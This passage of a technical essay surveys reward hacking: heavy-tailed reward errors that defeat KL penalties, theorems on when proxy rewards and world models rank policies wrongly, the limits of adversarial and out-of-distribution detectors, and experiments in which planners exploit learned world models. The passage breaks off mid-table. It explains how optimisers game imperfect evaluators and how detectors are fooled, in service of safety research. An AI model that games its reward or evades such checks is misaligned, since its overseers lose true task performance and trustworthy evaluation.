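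In the junk example, a penalty coefficient of 2 works acceptably well. Junk makes up 1.3% of the optimal policy's output, and the average true value rises from about 0 to +0.4. With a coefficient of 1, junk makes up 57% of the output and the average true value falls to −2.4. The penalty can therefore protect against this flaw, but a developer unaware of it would have no obvious reason to choose 2 over 1.

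Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, so no coefficient on the divergence penalty is large enough to prevent this. The policy imitates the reference almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

For example, if a reference model produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³, its reward exceeds 1,000 in one output in a billion. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its outputs raises the average reward by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15 from the reference model. A policy that exceeds one million in one output in 100,000 achieves the same gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003. A policy can therefore keep the gain and reduce the divergence penalty almost to zero by producing more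 extreme outputs less often.

This does not work if the tail is light. If the reference model's chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, either policy would have a divergence of about 10. More generally, Kwa and colleagues show that a small divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if true value is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy very close to the reference can have a very large average reward but almost no improvement in true value.

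The proof carries over to language models because they write by adding each new token (a word or piece of a word) to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore produce any chosen distribution over finished texts by adjusting the probability of each token.

Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might allow true value to grow too. They worry more about training in which developers cap the divergence, or keep adjusting the coefficient to hold it at a target. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its normal answers, how often it produces an overrated output, and how overrated those outputs are. Once the overrated outputs supply most of the reward, lowering the quality of normal answers loses little reward and frees some of the permitted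 divergence for more extreme outputs. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they don't prove that training would take this course.

A cap on the reward prevents unlimited scores. If the evaluator in the junk example could give no score above +3, junk would tie with every ordinary candidate worth more than that. If ties were broken at random, best-of-n with 100,000 candidates would pick junk only about 7% of the time, and the average true value would be +2.7 instead of −5. But a cap also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its designers clipped its reward.

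### A test for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the chatbot's texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's rewards for random tokens, but Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers put more weight on the chatbot's texts because a chatbot is a more realistic reference model than a random generator.

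Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed to find prompts that defeat chatbots' safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average reward by just 0.026. Keeping only the top-scoring one in about 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would result in the same divergence but raise the reward far more.

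These results are evidence against heavy-tailed rewards in two fairly small models. They are weaker evidence about the tails of the errors, because the experiment measured the reward, not the true value. The search also covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, so it could have missed much higher rewards.

Light-tailed errors do not by themselves prevent optimisation from reducing true value. Leo Gao and colleagues had already measured a fall in true value as optimisation against small reward models continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as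 it has.

### Reward functions that rank policies differently

Tail results require assumptions about the distribution of errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid such assumptions by asking only how two reward functions rank policies. Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J′(π) for the same quantity under a proxy, such as a learned reward model. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π₁ and π₂ with

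J(π₁) > J(π₂) and J′(π₁) < J′(π₂).

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and an improvement in the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it gives none for the kitchen, it never ranks a plan that cleans fewer rooms above one that cleans more.

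This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose that one policy cleans the attic with probability 60% and does nothing else, while another cleans it with probability 50% and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the worse policy has the higher proxy score.

A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other on a set of policies that contains an open set, they are equivalent on it. A proxy for a non-trivial true reward is therefore unhackable on such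 a set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, summed over all states and actions. If we plot policies by these frequencies, policies with the same value lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different values are parallel. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their surfaces lie at different angles or their values increase in opposite directions. Then, wherever the frequencies can change in every direction, some small change raises one value and lowers the other.

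The theorem still applies if we consider only policies close to the best possible, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. This is because both sets contain small regions in which the action probabilities can vary freely.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Given any reward function and a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues construct a different, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original. They gradually change the original function towards one that would reverse some ranking, and stop when two policies first tie, which merges two ranks without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory, adds a condition omitted from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line.

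The exception is of limited use to a developer. A search over a fixed list of policies satisfies its finiteness condition, but the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. Constructing one this way requires the true reward function, which would make a proxy unnecessary.

### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to a planner that has the right reward function but a world model that makes wrong predictions. J(π) is now a policy's value in the real environment and J′(π) is its value in the world model, with the same reward function in both. The world model is exploitable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ such that J(π₁) > J(π₂) but J′(π₁) < J′(π₂).

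The earlier proof does not carry over because a policy's value is not a linear function of the predicted transition probabilities. The new proof compares the gradients of J and J′. At any policy, the gradient of J is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities improve real performance fastest, and the gradient of J′ is the corresponding direction for predicted performance.

On a map of policies, the gradient of predicted performance might point north while the gradient of real performance points north-east. A short step west-north-west then improves predicted performance, because it goes slightly north, but worsens real performance, because it goes away from the north-east. The policies at the two ends of the step form an exploiting pair. Such a step exists whenever the gradients point in different directions.

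If instead the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the ranking of all policies is the same under the world model as in reality. This is because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space. A world model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless its ranking of those policies matches the true one or one of the two rankings is trivial. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

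There is no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. In each state, one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. The three policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no two world models can be unexploitable without also being equivalent, and the guarantee would require such a pair. The example poses no danger to a planner, because every world model in it gives the correct ranking. The paper leaves open which finite sets do allow such pairs.

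### A safe planning horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker property. A world model is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order and the two differ by more than ε in both predicted and real value. The paper derives how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead. Let δ be the largest error in the world model's predictions for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. The world model is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is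 at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model that is a hundred times more accurate. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

The formula gives the best possible worst-case limit, but typical reversals may be much smaller. For two exploitable pairs of models from the paper, each with an effective horizon of ten steps, the theorem limits reversals to 8.79 and 8.52, while the largest found were 0.66 and 4.35 respectively.

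A greater obstacle to using the formula is that δ is a maximum over every state and action. If the world model is completely wrong about one action in one unfamiliar state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps, however accurate the model is on its training data. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas Tian and colleagues' robot planner used continuous ones. The theorem supports the common practice of planning over short horizons, but it gives no guarantee for a planner that can reach states missing from its model's training data.

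### Whether a search reaches the reversal

Both ranking theorems prove that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. They do not show that the difference between the two is large, or that a search would move from the better policy to the worse one. On the map where the gradient of predicted performance points north and the gradient of real performance points north-east, gradient ascent on predicted performance would go north and improve real performance too. Real performance would start to fall only where the angle between the gradients exceeded 90 degrees.

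The definition also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would have great true value but earn no reward for clean dishes. The existence of such a policy makes the proxy hackable, but training is very unlikely to find it and then replace it with one that cleans dishes better. A simple behaviour with high true value and a low proxy score is more worrying, because training may reach it early and then move to a behaviour with a higher proxy score and lower true value.

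Skalse and colleagues nonetheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the weaker claim that the ranking alone cannot guarantee safety. The evaluator in the junk example is equally hackable at n = 100 and n = 100,000, but the smaller search gains 2.4 points on average and the larger one loses 5. The theorem does not distinguish these cases because it does not account for how common the junk is or how many candidates the search draws.

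Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the probability that optimisation encounters a sequence of policies in the wrong order. This would require assumptions about which policies a training run visits. They had avoided such assumptions because deep reinforcement learning's optimisation methods are poorly understood and their results vary widely between runs.

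## Why arbitrary inputs are harder to defend against than small changes

A search does harm only if it can reach an input that the evaluator badly overrates. One remedy would be to train the evaluator until no such input remains. Researchers have spent more than a decade on the similar task of making image classifiers label a photograph correctly after an attacker has slightly altered it. Their methods work moderately well, but they rely on facts about small changes that do not hold for inputs in general.

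### The two requirements

Suppose that a photograph x has the label y, such as "cat". An attacker may add a change δ to the pixels, provided that its size is at most ε. In many experiments ε is 8/255, so the attacker may shift each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels on a scale of 255, which people barely notice. Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimise

the average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum covers every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

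Here f is the network and L is its loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes the usual procedure. For each training image, an inner loop, called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss and brings the change back within the limit whenever it grows too large. An outer loop then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly.

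For an evaluator under optimisation, write U(x) for the score, V(x) for the true value and R for the set of inputs that the search can produce. The designer needs

U(x) − V(x) ≤ τ for every x in R,

where τ is the largest overestimate that the designer can tolerate. The first formula takes the worst small change to each image and averages over images. The second takes the worst case over everything within reach, and contains no starting image, no distance limit and no label.

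Arbitrary inputs are harder to defend against mainly because they need new labels. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so one human label covers every image within ε of the photograph, and the inner loop of adversarial training can generate millions of hard examples without further labelling. A plan that a search has just produced has no labelled example close to it, so someone has to simulate it, carry it out or judge it before training can use it.

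Even for images, a small change can make the original label wrong. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label altered images that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some permitted changes had produced images that no longer matched their original labels.

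The permitted changes also reach only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. The regions within 8/255 of its 50,000 training images together fill at most about one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of the space of possible images. Nearly all the images outside those regions are static that no camera would record, but a program that adjusts pixels directly can produce them. Real attackers don't have to stay close to a normal input either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malware can evade a detector without resembling any harmless program.

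Some methods can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a small region, which is useful where the correct answer also stays the same. Across R, the true value varies from one input to the next, and nobody has a formula for it to check the score against.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of success against small changes, is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Because this is an average, an evaluator with 99% robust accuracy could still seriously overestimate some inputs, and a planner searching for the maximum score would find one.

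The searcher also has unusually good access to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a developer may be able to defend a private model against attackers who can submit only a few queries. A planner cannot work under such a limit, because it needs a score for every plan it considers.

Finally, people may disagree about the right answer. In an experiment on altered photographs, someone has labelled each picture before the attack begins. A search over plans could propose moving a village to protect it from floods, and careful judges might disagree about whether that plan is good. A developer can average their ratings, but treating the average as the true value means deciding whose judgement counts. Until someone decides that, V(x) has no definite value, so nobody can check whether the evaluator has overrated the plan.

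### What works in the designer's favour

A classifier has to avoid errors in every direction. A search is sensitive mainly to overestimates. Let x* be the input with the highest score, and let x° be any good input that the search considers. If no overestimate exceeds τ and the evaluator underrates x° by at most σ, then

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − τ ≥ U(x°) − τ ≥ V(x°) − σ − τ.

With τ and σ both equal to 1, the chosen plan is at most two points worse than x°. This guarantee holds however much the evaluator underrates every other plan. A designer can therefore make the evaluator pessimistic about unfamiliar plans, with the only drawback being that it may miss good ones, provided that the evaluator can recognise which plans are unfamiliar.

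The evaluator may also abstain, in which case the planner drops the plan or asks a person. This helps only if a safe alternative exists. A robot arm can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic cannot safely do nothing. Frequent false alarms are also a problem because, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, they cause alarm fatigue in the people who have to respond.

The designer also controls the search, and can reduce the number of candidates, withhold gradients or limit the actions. V-JEPA 2, for example, restricts each movement of its robot arm. An outside attacker would not accept such limits. At the extreme, the designer could shrink R to small regions around labelled inputs, with the true value constant within each region. The requirement would then be a one-sided version of robustness to small changes, but the planner could hardly discover anything new.

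### Confidence far from the training data

Pessimism and abstention both require a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A common kind of network can be confident about inputs unlike any it has seen, so low confidence, the simplest signal to check, does not reliably identify them.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Consider a classifier with a single input number x and two classes:

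score for A = max(0, x)
score for B = max(0, −x).

The standard conversion to probabilities gives A a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the training examples of A lie near x = 2 and those of B near x = −2, the network is 88% confident about a typical A. At x = 20, far from all the training examples, its confidence in A is 99.9999998%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its scores are linear within each. If an input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate, so one class pulls ahead of the others and its probability approaches 1. The result requires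 only that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network.

Rescaling the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, and neither does rejecting low-confidence inputs, because the confidence on these inputs is high. Not all learned models have this problem. In a radial basis function network, which compares each input with stored examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. Hein and colleagues regard building neural networks with the same guarantee as an important open problem.

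A similar argument applies when the evaluator is a ReLU network with one uncapped output. Its score follows a straight line far enough along any direction. If that line slopes upwards and true value has a ceiling, the overestimate grows without limit. The argument does not directly apply to reward models for text, because their inputs are discrete words and their networks usually include operations that are not piecewise linear. It does not directly apply to images either, because pixel values are bounded.

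### Detecting an attack or resisting it

If confidence is unreliable, a designer could add a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Detectors can be fooled too, although their task looks easier than giving the right answer because they only have to notice that something is wrong. Early results were encouraging, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. They also showed that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

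Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why this should have been expected. Suppose a detector works for changes of size up to 8, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance 8, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and resists changes of size up to 4.

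The new classifier first passes the altered image to the detector and uses the label if the detector returns one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within distance 4 for any image the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. This search always succeeds, because the original image is within distance 4 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so its label must be correct. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

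A construction in the opposite direction turns a classifier that resists changes of size 4 into a detector that works up to size 8. Being able to reject inputs therefore doubles the size of change that a defender can handle, but achieves little more. Both constructions are far too slow to use because they search a whole region around every input. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, more than a lack of computing power, has limited robust classifiers.

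Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector reportedly achieved 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9, measured as straight-line distance between images. That implied a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Another team reported good detection of changes so large that an attacker could have turned a typical handwritten digit into a real example of a different digit. Most of the teams had tested only fixed attacks, not ones adapted to their detectors.

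The theorem does not transfer directly to optimised anomalies. Its proof needs a correctly labelled original and a measure of distance in which two short steps cannot add up to a very long one. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not cover even stickers placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of a sticker's size lacks this property. The theorem also counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error, so a designer who is willing to reject many good plans faces an easier problem than the one it addresses.

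### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to generalise to data that its developers could not collect. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings no algorithm can approach the best possible detector, however much ordinary training data it has.

Overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar data is one cause. Suppose a sensor's ordinary readings range from 0 to 10, and most unfamiliar inputs produce readings near 7 in one case and near 3 in another. A detector should treat a reading of 7 as suspicious in the first case but not in the second. The ordinary readings are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot learn which rule to use from them, however many it has. Fang and colleagues also identify practical conditions under which detection is learnable, so their result does not rule out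 useful detectors.

A plan's unfamiliarity is only a proxy for whether the evaluator overrates it. An unfamiliar plan may be inventive and excellent, and the evaluator may overrate a plan that looks ordinary.

Abstention can provide stronger guarantees if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule. Suppose a shelf has held 40 kilograms and collapsed under 45. A cautious model could predict that the shelf will hold anything up to 40 kilograms and collapse under 45 or more, and abstain in between. No weight an attacker proposes can cause an error, because every threshold that fits the evidence gives the same answer wherever the model makes a prediction.

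In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues extend this idea to more complicated rules. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from an ordinary source and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker with unlimited computing power may have chosen. It looks for another rule that fits the labelled examples but disagrees with the algorithm's own predictions on many of the test inputs, and it abstains on those inputs. It repeats this until no such rule remains. They prove that the algorithm makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on ordinary inputs.

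This guarantee requires an amount of labelled data that grows with the VC dimension of the possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. A single threshold has a VC dimension of 1, but those of modern neural networks are so large that the guarantee would require far more labels than developers have. The guarantee also limits only the share of errors, which may not be enough. If a batch contained a planner's 9,000 candidates, an error rate of 0.1% would allow nine errors, and the planner might choose one of them. The guarantee would be more useful for a batch of plans that a planner had already selected.

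*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Surbhi Goel and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time, some from an ordinary source and some from an attacker. The learner finds out the correct answer after each input, and may abstain on the attacker's inputs without penalty. If it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its number of errors depends on the VC dimension. When the distribution is unknown, the paper gives an algorithm for classes with a VC dimension of 1. Without abstention, an attacker could cause any number of errors even if the learner had only a single threshold to learn, by repeatedly choosing inputs between the highest known safe value and the lowest known unsafe one. A planner would not always learn the correct answer in time, since it normally observes the true cost only of the plans it carries out, and some mistakes are irreversible.

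### Training classifiers on fooling images and noise

After their evolutionary search produced meaningless images that a network confidently classed as digits, Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as an eleventh class, retrained the network and ran the search again. The search still produced meaningless images that the new network classed as digits with 99.99% confidence. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference. Retraining worked better for a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One round reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%.

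Hein and colleagues tested a more systematic version on four image collections. They made noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then smoothing the result. One set of classifiers received ordinary training, and a second also learned to give every class equal probability on noise images. A third learned to do the same on noise images that an inner loop had first altered to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. During testing, a longer search altered new noise images within the same limit.

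| CIFAR-10 classifier | Confidence on noise | Confidence on optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.5% | 100% |
| Trained on noise | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Trained on optimised noise | 10.0% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, 10% is the ideal result. The second classifier looks perfect on random noise but fails almost completely on noise selected by a search. The third resists the search, and its error rate on ordinary images is 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for the other two.

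Its confidence did not fall on all unfamiliar images. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, its average confidence was 76.4%, the same as with ordinary training. On classroom photographs it rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.5%. Confidence on pictures of house numbers did fall, from 80% to 26%. Training against one family of anomalies can therefore protect against a search within that family without lowering confidence on some other unfamiliar inputs.

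### How well classifiers resist small changes

Adversarial training has improved robustness to small changes, but this remains unsolved too. For the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data, Tramèr reports the following accuracies under attack in 2021:

| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 79% |
| 10/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 44% |

Accuracy fell by almost half as the limit rose to 13/255, which is still only about 5% of the brightness range. Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier reached 74% at 8/255 in 2024, using much more computing power and synthetic training images. They also studied how robustness improved with model size and with the quantity and quality of the data. They extrapolated these trends and expected robust accuracy to rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so they concluded that large further gains from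 scale alone would be impractical.

Defending against small changes is the easier task, because every training image has a known label and the attacker can alter an image only slightly. After a decade of work, the best classifiers still failed on about a quarter of the test images. These results do not measure resistance to unrestricted inputs, but they are a reason to doubt that work on small changes will also produce it.

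### Robust detection of unfamiliar images

The benchmarks closest to optimised anomalies test whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar images after an attacker has altered them. The detector scores each image by how unusual it looks. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, 50% is no better than guessing, and a value near 0% means the attack has reversed the ranking.

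Many outlier detectors work well until somebody attacks them. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a one-class version of CIFAR-10, in which photographs of one class, such as horses, count as ordinary and those of the other nine count as outliers. Each class takes a turn as the ordinary one. One detector built on a large pretrained model scored 99.6% on unaltered images, but only 0.3% after changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel.

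Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, found that standard benchmarks had largely left out such attacks. They examined 16 detectors that can be added to an already trained classifier, and rated only two as even partly robust. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector, so a planner optimising against the detector itself would be a harder test.

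Adversarial training of the classifier does not solve this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues show why with a two-dimensional toy example in which two squares contain ordinary data and two others contain outliers. A network trained against attacks on the ordinary data labelled all the altered ordinary points correctly, but still accepted some altered outliers. Training only against attacks on the outliers left the network vulnerable to attacks on the ordinary data. Only training against both kinds of attack removed both weaknesses, and their method, HALO, applies this to images.

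How well training on outliers works depends on which outliers are used. Mirzaei and colleagues analyse a simple case in which ordinary data cluster at a central point and outliers lie at a fixed distance from it in an unknown direction. If all the training outliers lie in one direction, the best detector is a flat boundary on that side. An attacker can then choose outliers on the opposite side, all of which pass, so the detector does no better than chance. If the training outliers cover every direction, the boundary surrounds the ordinary data and the detector catches every outlier. But the number of examples needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have thousands of dimensions.

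RODEO therefore generates outliers close to the ordinary data. For a class such as "screw", it finds related words, such as "nail", and descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". An image generator starts from noisy versions of ordinary images and steers them towards these words and descriptions. A filter discards images that still look ordinary, and adversarial training teaches a classifier to distinguish the rest from ordinary images. Across six datasets, the average AUROC under attack was 65.6% with these outliers, 36.5% with ImageNet photographs and 7.1% with random noise.

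*Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. Its detector, ZARND, uses a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the nearest ordinary images. With a normally trained network in its place, the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% to zero under attack.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) describes a different method, AROS, which draws on dynamical systems theory. It treats an image's internal representation as a point that moves over time according to a learned rule. Some positions are stable in Lyapunov's sense. A point that starts near one stays near it, and under a stronger condition returns to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. Training tries to place ordinary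 images and outliers around separate stable positions, so that a small perturbation cannot move an image from one to the other. Removing the stability terms from the training objective reduced the AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%.

| Method | Ordinary images and outliers | Largest change | AUROC before attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RODEO | One CIFAR-10 class and the other nine | 8/255 | 87.4% | 69.3% |
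| ZARND | One CIFAR-10 class and the other nine | 4/255 | 89.7% | 60.6% |
| HALO | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 83.4% | 48.9% |
| RODEO, tested by Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.6% | 35.9% |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 88.2% | 78.9% |

The figures for HALO come from PGD, and the others from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. In every row the attacker altered both the ordinary images and the outliers. RODEO's results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. Across the 11 collections in its original evaluation, RODEO averaged 83.7% before attack and 63.8% under AutoAttack, but on photographs of industrial products its score fell from 61.5% to 14.2%.

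AROS has by far the best result under attack, but its developers ran the tests. Tramèr's survey gives a reason to wait for attacks designed by other people. His method for spotting implausible claims cannot be applied to the AUROC figures in the table, because an AUROC alone does not determine a detector's error rate at any given threshold.

Part of this test is too severe for an evaluator that a planner optimises against, because the planner gains nothing by making good plans look unusual. Only attacks that make outliers look ordinary matter, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues report these separately. Averaged over their six collections of outliers, these attacks lower HALO's AUROC from 91% to 80%, compared with 62% when the attacker also alters ordinary inputs.

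In other respects the benchmarks are much too lenient. Each attack starts from a natural photograph and changes every pixel by at most 8/255, whereas a search for a high score can start anywhere, move any distance and keep only the best attempt. The stability behind AROS applies only near the resting points, so it doesn't protect against an input that starts in a region leading to the wrong one. AUROC also averages over pairs of images, while a planner needs only one outlier that the detector accepts. For AROS under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a threshold that identifies 95% of one group correctly misjudges 45% of the other.

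An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows what can happen when a search leaves the region covered by training. They trained a house-number classifier on optimised noise. When they searched within 0.3 of a noise image, its average confidence was only 10.1% and its AUROC was 100%. They then multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident, and clipped the pixel values back to the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident in half of the clipped images.

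## Experiments with planners and learned world models

A planner that searches with a learned world model can also move outside the training data. In a simulator, researchers can execute the plan and compare the actual outcome with the predicted one, so planning is the most direct test of whether an agent's search exploits errors in its own evaluator.

### A reactor and a running robot

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack on the agent's own predictions. In one example, they trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated three-valve chemical reactor operating under a conventional controller. A gradient planner then used the network to choose valve settings for the next 30 hours that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour.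 The plan changed the settings abruptly, and the simulated plant behaved very differently from the network's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit.

The remedy was a second network, a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise from records of past operation. It alters familiar sequences of states and actions very little and unfamiliar ones much more, so the planner can penalise unfamiliar plans by subtracting the size of the alteration from their scores. With this penalty, the plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controller, and the prediction stayed close to the real outcome.

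How badly a planner exploited its model depended on the task and the search method. On a task with a single control, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Boney and colleagues found no exploitation. On a two-legged running robot with six controls, the gradient planner failed completely without the penalty but earned an average return of 12,796 with it. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans instead of following gradients, earned 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, though its results varied by about 3,000 around these averages.

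The penalty also discouraged exploration. When the model kept learning from the robot's experience, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes and stayed below what a rival method without the penalty eventually achieved. Boney and colleagues argued that a planner would not exploit the autoencoder's own errors. Their results are consistent with this but come from only six simulated systems.

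### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues measured how often planners exploit already released world models, including DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained general-purpose image encoder, and LeWM, which learns its own encoder. Researchers usually let a planner act, observe the result and plan again, then record whether it eventually succeeds. Tian and colleagues instead ran a single search of 30 rounds and, after each round, executed the current plan from the original starting position.

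The clearest decline was on Wall, the two-room navigation task, where success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. In a typical failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Success fell less on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube, the robot-arm task, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task. On all three tasks, 30 rounds reduced the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

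These totals understate the losses, because a planner may solve new problems in later rounds while failing others it had already solved. Tian and colleagues therefore define the adversarial rate as the share of problems solved in at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 of 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

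They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples candidates in rounds but, instead of keeping an elite, averages them, giving more weight to those with low predicted costs. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. PointMaze is a maze, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Adversarial rate |
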